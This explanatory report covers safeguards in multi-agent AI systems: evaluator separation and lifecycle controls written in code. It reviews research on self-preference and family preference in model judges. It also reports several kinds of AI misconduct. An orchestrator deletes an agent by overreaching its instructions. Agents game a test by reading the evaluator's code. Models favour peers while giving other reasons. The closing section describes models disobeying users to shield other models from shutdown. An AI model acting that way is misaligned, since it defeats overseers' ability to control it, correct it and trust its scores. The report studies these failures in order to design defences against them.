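# Separating evaluators from the models they evaluate, and fixing model lifecycle actions in code, in multi-agent AI systems

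## What are these two safeguards, and what are they for?

A multi-agent system consists of several AI models, or several running copies of one model, that pass work to each other and act through software tools. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Such a model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools, because some of the text it produces then has effects outside the conversation, such as changing a file, sending a payment or starting another agent. Developers often give some models authority over others. For example, one model may assign tasks while another grades the results, and the grade can determine whether the graded model stays in service.

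Two safeguards address that authority. The first separates the evaluator, which is the model, program or person that scores a model's work, from the model that did the work. The second uses fixed code to control lifecycle actions, which are creating, copying, scaling, updating, pausing, replacing or deleting a model or a running agent. No model decides on these actions by interpreting its instructions. Both ideas originated outside AI and draw on computer security of the 1970s and 1980s and on economists' writing about supervisors who side with the people they supervise.

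### A claims department run by agents

In an invented example, an insurance company runs twelve claims-handling agents. Each one reads a claim, compares it with the customer's policy, asks for missing documents and proposes a payment. An orchestrator, the model or program that hands out tasks to the other agents, assigns incoming claims. When a claim arrives with a two-hundred-page medical file, the agent handling it may start a subagent to read the file and report back. A subagent is any agent that the orchestrator or another agent starts for part of a task. Once a week an evaluator, usually called a judge in studies of model grading, reads a sample of each agent's closed claims and gives the agent a score from 0 to 100. The company retires any agent that scores below 70. To retire an agent, the company stops it and withdraws its access to the tools, but keeps its records.

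Researchers have already built something close to this. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) describes OneManCompany, a system modelled on a firm with a personnel office, in which an "HR agent" reviews each working agent every three projects. An agent that fails three reviews in a row goes onto an improvement plan with coaching and closer supervision. If it fails once more, the system automatically removes it by shutting down its software container, then looks for a replacement. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes a smaller arrangement, in which one manager model both assigns work to a worker model and checks the results. On 200 software-repair tasks, a strong manager with a weak worker solved 62%, about as many as the strong model working alone (60%), while using far less output from the more expensive strong model. Such savings are a large part of why people let models manage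 other models.

All seven lifecycle actions can come up in the claims department. For each, the company can let a model decide, fix the decision in code, or leave it to a person.

| Action | In the claims department | If a model decides | If fixed code decides | If a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Start an agent for a new line of business, such as flood claims | The orchestrator notices flood claims and writes the new agent's instructions | Code starts agents only from a list of approved types | A manager approves each new agent |
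| Copy | Duplicate an agent along with its working notes | The orchestrator duplicates whichever agent it rates best | Code permits one copy and strips customer data from the notes | A technician makes the copy on request |
| Scale | Run sixteen agents instead of twelve after a storm | The orchestrator judges the backlog too long | Code adds an agent for every fifty waiting claims, up to sixteen | A manager sets the number each morning |
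| Update | Change an agent's instructions or the model it runs on | The evaluator rewrites a weak agent's instructions | Code installs only versions that passed a fixed test | An engineer releases the new version |
| Pause | Stop sending an agent claims | The orchestrator finds the agent's recent work odd | Code pauses an agent after three rejected payments in an hour | A supervisor stops the agent |
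| Replace | Retire an agent and give its open claims to a new one | The orchestrator picks the successor | Code starts the standard version and transfers the claims | A manager picks the successor |
| Delete | End an agent for good | The orchestrator weighs the score against other considerations | Code retires an agent that scores below 70 | A manager signs off each retirement |

A model that decides any of these has discretion, meaning it can decide an action by interpreting instructions written in ordinary language. A hard-coded constraint is instead a limit that ordinary software outside the model enforces and that the model's output cannot change. It can be either a decision rule or a policy gate. A decision rule is fixed code that uses evaluation results to choose between keep, retry, replace and retire, without involving a model. A policy gate lets a model request actions, but every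 request must pass through the gate, which allows or refuses it by fixed rules. The company could combine them by letting the orchestrator propose extra agents after a storm, subject to a policy gate, while a decision rule retires weak agents based on the score alone.

These questions have long had answers for ordinary programs. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares rules about who may create agents to the privileges an operating system requires before one program may start another. It compares ways of ending a misbehaving agent to the signals and sandboxes an operating system uses to stop a program.

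### Two failures that look alike from outside

If the company finds at the end of a quarter that it has kept poor agents and lost good ones, this could have happened in two quite different ways.

The scores may have been wrong. Suppose agent 7's work deserves a 66, but the evaluator runs on the same model as agent 7 and gives it a 71. The five extra points are due to self-preference, an evaluator's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality deserves. When the two models differ but come from the same developer or model line, the bias is called family preference. Researchers have found that some models favour or shield other models. Because an agent stays if its score reaches 70, a five-point bias effectively lowers the threshold to 65 for the favoured agents. The bias is hard to notice because it changes the outcome only for agents that deserve between 65 and 70.

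Alternatively, the scores may have been right, but a model with the power to create or delete agents used that power wrongly. Suppose Agent 4's score of 74 is fair. The orchestrator has a tool that deletes agents, and is instructed to retire agents that fall below standard and to keep the department efficient. Agent 4 is slow because it gets the difficult claims. The orchestrator interprets efficiency as speed and deletes Agent 4. This could happen without a bad motive or an unreasonable reading of the instructions.

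Separating the evaluator from the model it evaluates is meant to prevent wrong scores, while hard-coded constraints limit what the orchestrator can do with its power. Even a perfect version of one safeguard would not replace the other. If the company had a perfect policy gate but a biased evaluator, the gate would compare agent 7's score of 71 with the threshold of 70 and, correctly following its rule, keep the agent every week. If the evaluator were perfectly impartial but the orchestrator were unconstrained, the orchestrator could still delete agent 4 after the evaluator reported a score of 74. If anything, the fixed rule makes the evaluator matter more, because an orchestrator with discretion might notice that agent 7's customers keep complaining and disregard the 71, while the code would apply the threshold regardless.

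The division also follows from what each job needs. Deciding whether a letter to a bereaved customer explains the refusal properly takes judgement that nobody knows how to write as fixed code, but code can easily check whether 74 is below 70. *AgentWard* (2026), a security design for autonomous agents, makes a similar distinction. It states that starting an agent and executing its actions require deterministic enforcement, while handling input, memory and decisions benefits from software that interprets meaning. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly states that its controls constrain what an agent may do but not what the model says, which includes any score it gives.

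### An instruction and a refusal

The company could try to protect agent 4 by adding "Never delete an agent that scored 70 or more" to the orchestrator's prompt, the text that a model receives before it responds. The model's input would also include the week's scores, messages from the other agents and perhaps passages from the claims themselves, and its output would depend on all of this. Most of the time it would comply, but compliance depends on how it interprets the rule, such as whether it counts replacing an agent or pausing it indefinitely as deleting it.

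With a constraint in code, the orchestrator can still request the deletion of agent 4. Ordinary software then looks up the score in a record that the orchestrator cannot alter, finds 74 and returns an error. Agent 4 keeps running even if the orchestrator has an excellent argument for deleting it, because the software does not take that argument into account.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents to operating systems, argues that a written rule is weak because it reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted material it should control. That material can override the rule, however careful the wording or the training. The check therefore belongs outside the model, and it must also cover every path to the action. Using a second model to guard the first is not enough, because the second still receives text that the first controls. By this standard, a "guard" model is a kind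 of evaluator, with an evaluator's weaknesses, and not a hard-coded constraint. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) states the general principle that "the governor must be separate from the governed", and calls it a category error to expect a model to enforce systemic rules on itself.

A system can use both forms at once. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), which tests systems whose agents improve programs through repeated trials, reports adding both to one of them, CORAL. The researchers added a strict prohibition on reading the evaluator's source code to CORAL's instruction file. They also extended an existing safeguard into a hook (a small program that intercepts the agent's operations) that denies any attempt to read, write or search the evaluator, even if the agent overlooks the prohibition.

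Some developers would go further and remove dangerous tools from the agent altogether. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) argues that permission checks at the moment of action are the wrong primary safeguard, since a model that can see a dangerous tool can also reason about using it and probe the rules for exceptions. If the tool is not in the list the model receives, the model sees no way to call it. In the claims department, the orchestrator would have no delete tool, and a separate program would retire agents based on their weekly scores. This works well for deletion, because the orchestrator does not need that power. It works less well for scaling, because the company may want the orchestrator to assess the backlog and only want to limit how much it can scale in response.

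A gate that refuses an action has to notify the model. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary between an agent and the outside world, requires the monitor to tell the agent when it has refused a held action, so that the agent does not carry on as if the action had happened. In the example, an orchestrator that isn't told of the refusal will treat agent 4 as gone and give agent 4's open claims to agent 9, and two agents will then propose payment on the same claim.

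### Roots in computer security

In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences kept outsiders away but did little against a user who had legitimate access and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, proposed what it called a reference monitor. The monitor checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of the types of reference that an outside authority has allowed. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

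Anderson treats the third requirement as equally important, because without it nobody can know whether the first two hold. He applied the test to a Honeywell system then in use. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the supervisor program that worked on the user's behalf ran with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke it. The supervisor could not count as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A language model used as the monitor would fail the size test by a much wider margin.

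Anderson's report also contains a small table of permissions, borrowed from Graham and Denning, that covers what a program may do to other programs as well as to files. The permissions include the rights to block, enable and stop, so a reference monitor could govern lifecycle actions from the beginning. The monitor only enforces the permissions, and in the claims department an evaluator judges who should have them.

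Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, four of which bear directly on the orchestrator and its delete tool:

- Least privilege: every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. An orchestrator that assigns claims needs no power to delete agents.
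- Complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. If the gate remembers last week's 68 after agent 4 has earned a 74, it is checking against a stale authority.
- Separation of privilege: a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different parties can hold the keys. Retirement might need both a low score from the evaluator and the consent of a manager.
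- Fail-safe defaults: access should rest on permission, so that the absence of a rule means refusal. If the evaluator crashes and agent 4 has no score this week, nobody may delete it.

The argument for the last of these is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, while a mistake in one that lists forbidden actions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder presented all eight as warnings that a design deserves a careful second look if it violates one, not as absolute rules.

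Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a concern for the second safeguard, which relies on simplicity and complete mediation. Even least privilege is in doubt for agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them, and that the principle is hard to apply because a language model can carry out so many different functions that nobody can list in advance what access an agent will need.

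### Roots in organisations

Companies had their own version of the two keys before they had computers. It is called separation of duties, and it means that no single party may both carry out and approve a sensitive action. In a purchase, one employee authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods and a third authorises payment, so getting a false invoice paid takes more than one dishonest person. David Clark and David Wilson brought the principle into computer security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military systems mostly guard secrets, whereas businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records, and that separation of duties is one of the main defences against both. They also proposed that whoever certifies a software procedure may not run it. In the claims department, the agent that settles a claim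 would not score it, the evaluator that scores it would not carry out the retirement, and none of the agents could edit the rule that sets the threshold at 70.

Separation of duties assumes that the separated parties do not conspire. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, the economist Jean Tirole examines what happens when they do. He considers an organisation with three levels: a principal who owns the result, a supervisor who observes the work and an agent who does it. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults, and the principal sees only that parts arrive.

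If every payment is visible, the principal can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage regardless of the report. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can reward the worker according to the reported faults. But if the engineer and worker can secretly transfer money or favours to each other, they can share the extra pay the worker gets for a low fault count, so the engineer under-reports. In this extreme case the report is worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole supports the theory with the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French state enterprises, where management found it very hard to get information about the workshops from the foremen, who mostly sided with their workers. He concludes that organisations will tend to run on impersonal rules, and that people in the middle will use less discretion than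 their position would allow.

If the company is the principal, the evaluator is the supervisor and the claims-handling agent is the worker, the second safeguard looks much like Tirole's impersonal rule. The analogy is imperfect because a model evaluator draws no wage and may inflate a score through self-preference, without any bargain. A remedy that works by breaking up bargains may therefore not reduce that bias. More broadly, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that management structures designed for people are a reasonable starting point for agents but rest on human constraints that agents may not share, and that whether they remain the best approach is an open question.

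Part of the analysis applies without any assumption about motives. The rule that retires agents scoring below 70 is impersonal, but the supervisor still produces the scores. Tirole notes that his extreme result weakens if the principal can observe an outcome correlated with true quality, because the principal can then tie the supervisor's reward to that outcome. The claims department has such outcomes, such as the share of each agent's decisions that customers overturn on appeal. By comparing those figures with the weekly scores, a company can check the evaluator against data the evaluator did not produce.

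## Are models impartial when they judge other models?

If the evaluator in the claims department runs on the same model as agent 7 and gives agent 7 the highest score of the week, the score may reflect self-preference, or agent 7 may have done the best work. A model that writes clear letters to customers is probably also good at recognising them, so it may be right when it ranks its own first. The share of comparisons that an evaluator awards to itself therefore depends on both the quality of its work and any bias in its own favour. Used alone as a measure of bias, that share can make a good model look biased when it is not, or hide the bias of a weak one.

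*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of why a model's rankings of its own answers need to be compared with other evaluators' rankings to detect bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but this may partly reflect their quality, since they also came first in 69.3% of the rankings by all eight evaluators in the study. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but they were the weakest in the study, and it still ranked them higher than the other evaluators did.

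To measure how much a model favours its own work, researchers have to control for quality. They can have different evaluators judge the same work, or have one evaluator judge both its own work and another model's work of equal quality. Researchers use both methods, and their estimates of the remaining favouritism differ widely.

### One medical answer, eight evaluators

Ansari and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen line, answer 620 medical questions and then evaluate the same set of answers. Practising American physicians had submitted the questions, which covered 30 specialties, to a medical question-answering platform. For each question, each model received all eight answers at once, in random order and without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and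 completeness, then ranked the eight from best to worst with no ties.

The same models also played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, while a model from outside the study played the patient. The evaluators ranked each consultation after two, four, six and eight turns. With two smaller checks, the total came to 13,760 judgements.

The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the rank that an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank it gets from everyone else. For model j and question q, with J evaluators:

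D(j,q) = [1 / (J − 1)] × (sum of the ranks that the other evaluators give j's answer) − (the rank that j gives its own answer)

Rank 1 is best, so a positive D means that the model ranks its own answer higher than the other evaluators do on average. Suppose a model ranks its answer third, and the other seven evaluators rank it 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Their average is 33/7, or about 4.7, so D is about +1.7. Writing a good answer doesn't by itself produce a positive D, because all eight evaluators rank the same text. General strictness or generosity doesn't affect D either, because every evaluator assigns the same eight ranks.

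On average, the evaluators ranked their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than the other evaluators ranked them (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). This is about 17% of the maximum possible difference of seven positions in a list of eight. All eight evaluators favoured themselves, though by very different amounts.

| Evaluator | Mean rank of its answers (all evaluators) | Answer Rank Bias | Its score for its own answers minus the others' (0–5 scale) | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
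|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

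The score and rank columns can show opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other evaluators did, yet ranked them above nearly all the competition. Presumably it marks everybody strictly, but itself a little less so. This matters to the claims department because 0.75 points on a five-point scale is 15 points out of 100. With an evaluator like Terra, a rule that retires every agent below 70 would retire many agents, including Terra's own, while a rule that retires the lowest-ranked agent each month would mostly spare Terra's own.

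A model might favour itself because it writes in the style that the rubric, or list of criteria, rewards. To test this, the researchers had the evaluators rank the answers to 100 of the questions again without a rubric. The bias was +1.26 positions, about the same as before. Seven of the eight evaluators still clearly favoured themselves, and the exception, Qwen 3.8 27B, had shown the smallest bias in the first ranking.

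In the main experiment, the evaluators favoured their own answers even though nobody had told them which ones were theirs. The researchers then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the author's name on every answer. This lowered the bias by 0.094 positions (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148), from +1.24 to +1.15. Something in the text itself therefore seems to cause the bias, perhaps its style, its layout or the kind of evidence it cites.

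The subject of the question made little difference to the bias, which ranged from +0.91 positions in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, a spread that could be due to chance. In the simulated consultations, the bias was about half as large, between +0.53 and +0.62, and showed no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

However, Answer Rank Bias treats the other evaluators' average as the standard, and they may be wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol recommends the right dose of a drug and the other models favor a different one, Sol will correctly rank its own answer higher than they do, and the measure will count this as bias. Physicians could settle such cases, but their blinded review was incomplete when the study appeared. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, and each evaluator ranked each set of answers once, so the study doesn't show how much the figures would vary on a second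 run.

### Telling a strong family from a favoured one

The company might use different models as evaluator and agents but buy them all from one developer. Ansari and colleagues found that evaluators ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than evaluators from other families did, but that average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) removed this overlap by never showing an evaluator its own output, so any favouritism had to be family preference.

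The answers and the evaluators came from four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. These models are older and much less capable than the ones Ansari and colleagues tested. One evaluator from each family compared answers two at a time and named the better one. Each evaluator judged all six pairings of the four families on 194 prompts, in both orders of presentation, for a total of 9,312 judgements. An answer earned 1 point if the evaluator chose it in both orders, and half a point if the choice changed with the order.

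An evaluator's support for a family is the average number of points it gives that family. Each comparison splits one point between two answers, so an evaluator's support for the four families always adds up to 2.00, an average of 0.5. The results form a table of sixteen cells, with evaluators as rows and evaluated families as columns, and there are two ways to look for favour in it.

One obvious test is to compare, along each evaluator's row, its score for its own family with its average score for the other three. The Qwen evaluator gave Qwen answers 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi evaluator gave Yi answers 0.497 and the other families an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, Qwen is heavily biased towards its own family and Yi is almost unbiased.

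Reading down each column shows that Qwen's and Yi's evaluators favored their own family's answers equally. The other three evaluators supported Qwen answers at 0.544 on average and Yi answers at 0.421, and in both cases the family's own evaluator added only 0.076. Qwen had looked biased because its answers were good and every evaluator preferred them. Yi had looked fair because its answers were poor and its own evaluator raised them only to the average.

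The column comparison is the better guide because it cancels out the general strength of the evaluated family. Each cell equals 0.5 + b + γ, where b is that strength and γ is the effect specific to that pairing of evaluator and family. Both are defined to average to zero across the table. The row comparison then equals 4/3 × (b + γ), while the column comparison equals 4/3 × γ because b is the same throughout a column. The strength term adds 0.084 to Qwen's row figure and subtracts 0.080 from Yi's. Across the four families, the row figures had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality, so anyone who used them to find biased evaluators would mostly have found the models that wrote good answers.

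After this correction, all four families show a preference: 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and for Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. The overall figure is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), but it falls to 3.7 without Qwen as an evaluator. By comparison, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of models, was 1.09 points in the copy that Awuni and colleagues used, though the two quantities measure different things.

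The researchers also tested familiarity as an explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and text that resembles its own writing gets higher probabilities. For each answer, they measured how predictable the first 400 characters were to the evaluator. Answers from the evaluator's own family were about twice as predictable per token as answers from other families. When they added this measure to a statistical model of the choices, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

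This finding does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. A common cause could make an answer both more predictable to the evaluator and better in its judgment, and coefficients in this type of model shift for technical reasons when a variable is added. Only an experiment that varied an answer's familiarity while holding its quality constant could settle the question. Still, the finding is consistent with what Ansari and colleagues saw when they named the authors. An evaluator that responds to familiar text can favour answers from related models even when they are unlabelled.

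In 55.4% of the comparisons, the evaluator changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Indecision alone cannot explain a rate above 50%, because an evaluator that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.5. Gemma must mostly have been choosing whichever answer came first. Awuni and colleagues scored every such reversal as a tie, which keeps position bias from being mistaken for family preference but also erases any real preference on those pairs. Among the pairs where the evaluator kept its choice, the overall lift was 21.1 points, but these pairs are a selected group with a different mix of evaluators, and the researchers do not offer the figure as a corrected estimate.

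### How much of it is confusion?

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the earlier literature mistook uncertainty for self-preference. For example, an evaluator might compare its answers to 100 questions with a rival's. Its answer is better on 60 of them. It votes for itself on 50 of those 60, and also on 20 of the 40 where the rival's answer is better, so it votes for itself 70 times when it should have done so 60 times. Earlier studies had come to focus on the 40 questions where the rival was better, and would have read the evaluator's 50% rate of voting for itself there as harmful self-preference.

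But those 40 questions are the ones the evaluator itself got wrong. If it could not solve the problem, it may well be unable to tell which solution is right, and then it will often vote for the wrong one, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control in which they replace the evaluator's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and ask the evaluator to choose between that answer and the same rival's. If the evaluator in the example now votes for the other model's wrong answer 18 times out of 40, or 45%, only 5 of the original 50 percentage points are related to authorship.

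They reran four earlier experiments in this way, with 16 models, nine sets of tasks and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B had voted for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time. With the control, the figure was −5.1 points, meaning that the model favored other models' wrong answers slightly more than its own.

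The remaining excess varies by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it rose steadily with size among the Qwen 2.5 models, from 2.8 points for the model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 19.3 points for the one with 72 billion. Llama 3.3 70B kept an excess of 23.3 points. So the critique removes most of the bias from small models that were largely guessing, but leaves a fair amount in the larger ones that people would be more likely to choose as evaluators. All of these models are old by now, and the experiment provides no direct evidence about Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

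The 89.6% also depends heavily on the scores the earlier method gave. That method recorded a self-preference of 50% for an evaluator that chooses at random, because such an evaluator votes for its own wrong answers half the time. On one set of general instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B's score went from 49.8% to −0.2 after correction, about what random choice would produce. The 89.6% measures how much the earlier method overstated the bias, so it cannot simply be subtracted from results that other methods produced.

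### Can uncertainty explain the newer results?

Neither Ansari and colleagues nor Awuni and colleagues used a substitute answer, but their figures allow a partial check. An evaluator that ranked eight answers by guessing would place its own at 4.5 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above an average of 89.5% of the other seven, or at a position of about 1.7, while the other evaluators placed the same answers at about 4.7. If Sol had been guessing, it would have shown almost no measured bias, but its bias was the largest in the study.

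The same check works for the whole panel. If all eight evaluators guessed, or all agreed perfectly, they would on average rank their own answers above half of the competing answers. The actual average is 65%. If only the weakest writers guessed, that could raise the average somewhat by moving their own answers from the bottom to the middle, but the two Qwen models account for little of the excess over 50%.

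The check gives a less clear result in the study of the four families. An evaluator that could not tell answers apart would support every family at a rate of 0.5. Other evaluators supported Yi's answers at only 0.421, so a Yi evaluator that was guessing would show a lift of 0.079 for its own family. The measured lift was 0.076, which may therefore reflect guessing as much as favouritism. Qwen, Gemma and Llama evaluators supported their own families at 0.620, 0.543 and 0.542, all above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

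An evaluator may also be confidently wrong rather than guessing. It may make a mistake in its own answer and then score that answer highly, but it would score another model's answer just as highly if it contained the same mistake. Comparing evaluators on a fixed answer counts this as self-preference, and the control that Roytburg and colleagues propose could show that it isn't.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, come closest to supplying such a control for more recent models. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, and had two others, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer out of 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the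 researchers counted how often the model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they gave the same model equally good pairs in which neither answer was its own, designated one answer in advance, and counted how often the model chose that one both times. They defined the bias as the first rate minus the second.

An evaluator that chooses at random will pick its own answer twice in a row a quarter of the time, and a designated other model's answer equally often, so its measured bias is zero. An evaluator that always picks the first answer will never pick the same one twice, because the order is reversed the second time, so its measured bias is also zero. The design therefore keeps random choice and position bias, the two faults that affect the other studies, from being counted as self-preference.

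Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured the others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers in 74.1% of the pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Seven of the 20 were poor evaluators, picking the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the gap was wide. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08 and three were in between.

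Two other models judged which pairs were equal in quality, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.658). Three human experts who sorted the hardest cases agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs, so a fair number of the pairs treated as equal probably weren't. The baseline also averages over all the other models, so it cannot show whether LongCat-Flash-Chat would equally favor an unrelated model with a similar writing style. The researchers acknowledge that they have not separated self-preference from family preference.

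They also tried a remedy on the four models with the largest positive bias. The evaluator compared the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these judgments replaced a single overall verdict. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average, mostly because LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%. Asking the evaluator to reason step by step before deciding did not reliably help, and sometimes raised the bias slightly. Roytburg and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects once they had applied their control.

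Two other studies found no general self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten evaluators rated selections made by models, including themselves, and at first seemed to rate their own higher. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, but nearly every other evaluator also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Every apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and excluded two evaluators that hardly distinguished good selections from bad. With all ten evaluators included, the average effect was still not significant, although individual evaluators differed considerably. A mixture of models that favour themselves and models that do the reverse, which Yang and colleagues describe, would produce such an average.

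*Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which studied whether AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them, also tested whether its evaluators favoured their makers. The estimates of this bias for seven companies ranged from −0.005 to +0.016, and none differed significantly from zero. These results concern only loyalty to a company, and an evaluator without such loyalty could still favour text that resembles its own.

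The evidence indicates that some current models favour their own free-form writing by enough to change a ranking. A standard correction, such as taking five points off whenever the evaluator and the agent share a model, isn't supported because the effect ranges from strongly positive to negative across models and also varies with the task and the method of measurement. The claims department would therefore have to measure this bias in its own evaluator, using its own letters. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of evaluators from several model families, but these help only to the extent that their members don't share the same errors.

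### When another model's welfare or survival is at stake

In all these experiments the evaluator compared texts, and nothing happened to the models that wrote them. In the claims department, an agent that gets a low score is terminated. That consequence might influence an evaluator's scores even if the evaluator has no preference for the agent's writing.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studies how models treat other models that they could help or harm. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider another's possible benefit or harm for its own sake. The study measures only whether a model behaves as if it took that benefit or harm into account, so its results don't depend on the contested question of whether models have any welfare.

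The researchers put five models (Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) into seven settings. In one, the model manages a subagent, and a reviewer leaves insulting comments on the subagent's code. The researchers record whether the model comforts the subagent or files a complaint. In another, the model has filled a shared queue for computing time, and a second agent arrives that can't run anything unless the model gives up some of its places. In a third, the model has to build an experiment that might distress its subject, for instance by giving a model an impossible task, and the researchers look at whether it objects or adds protections that nobody requested.

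Averaged over the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed such regard 38% of the time and the other four models between 27% and 32%. The ranking varied by setting. Grok, for example, was among the least considerate overall, yet gave up places in the queue most readily. Behaviour also varied by role. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted a distressed subagent in 43% of cases when they were its manager, but comforted a struggling peer in only 14%. The study comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so the developer of the highest-scoring model also designed the test.

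For a company that lets models manage other models, the differences between recipients matter more than the averages. Rates of considerate behaviour towards a model's own family and towards other families differed by up to 13 percentage points. Claude and Gemini were more considerate towards their own families, while Grok was less considerate towards other Grok models. Claude's gap was close to zero in the manager setting, which most resembles an orchestrator and its subagents, but much of Gemini's gap came from that setting and the one with the struggling peer.

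Labels also had a much larger effect when two agents competed for resources than they had on the medical rankings. The researchers varied the other agent's model and its displayed name independently, and found that Claude's sharing depended on the name rather than the underlying model. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of trials when it was displayed as Opus 4.8, and to Opus 4.8 in only 15% when it was displayed as GPT-5.5. Claude seldom mentioned the name in its stated reasons. It usually described sharing with an agent labelled as Claude as efficient, and said it refused others because it needed to concentrate on its own task. A company that checks for favouritism by reading an orchestrator's explanations could easily miss it.

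These findings do not show that a considerate model would give a false score. Cassel and colleagues raise the possibility that regard for other models could encourage a monitor to side with the model it monitors, but they state that nobody has established this link in current models, and their own experiments do not establish it. They also cannot say whether concern for the recipient caused the behaviour, because a general aversion to distressed language or ordinary helpfulness could have had the same result. The settings concern comfort, shared resources and the design of experiments, and none includes a score that decides whether a model stays in service.

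*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that all eight models tested sometimes disobeyed the user to protect another model from shutdown, though no one had asked them to protect it.

One objection is that researchers constructed the situations in which this happened. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, notes that the scenarios involved a fictional company and that doing the assigned task faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. He also cites Google DeepMind research that traced earlier reports of models protecting themselves largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such wording, the behaviour almost vanished. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained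 no such language. This answers the objection about wording, but it remains unclear how often a model at work in an ordinary company would meet a comparable situation.

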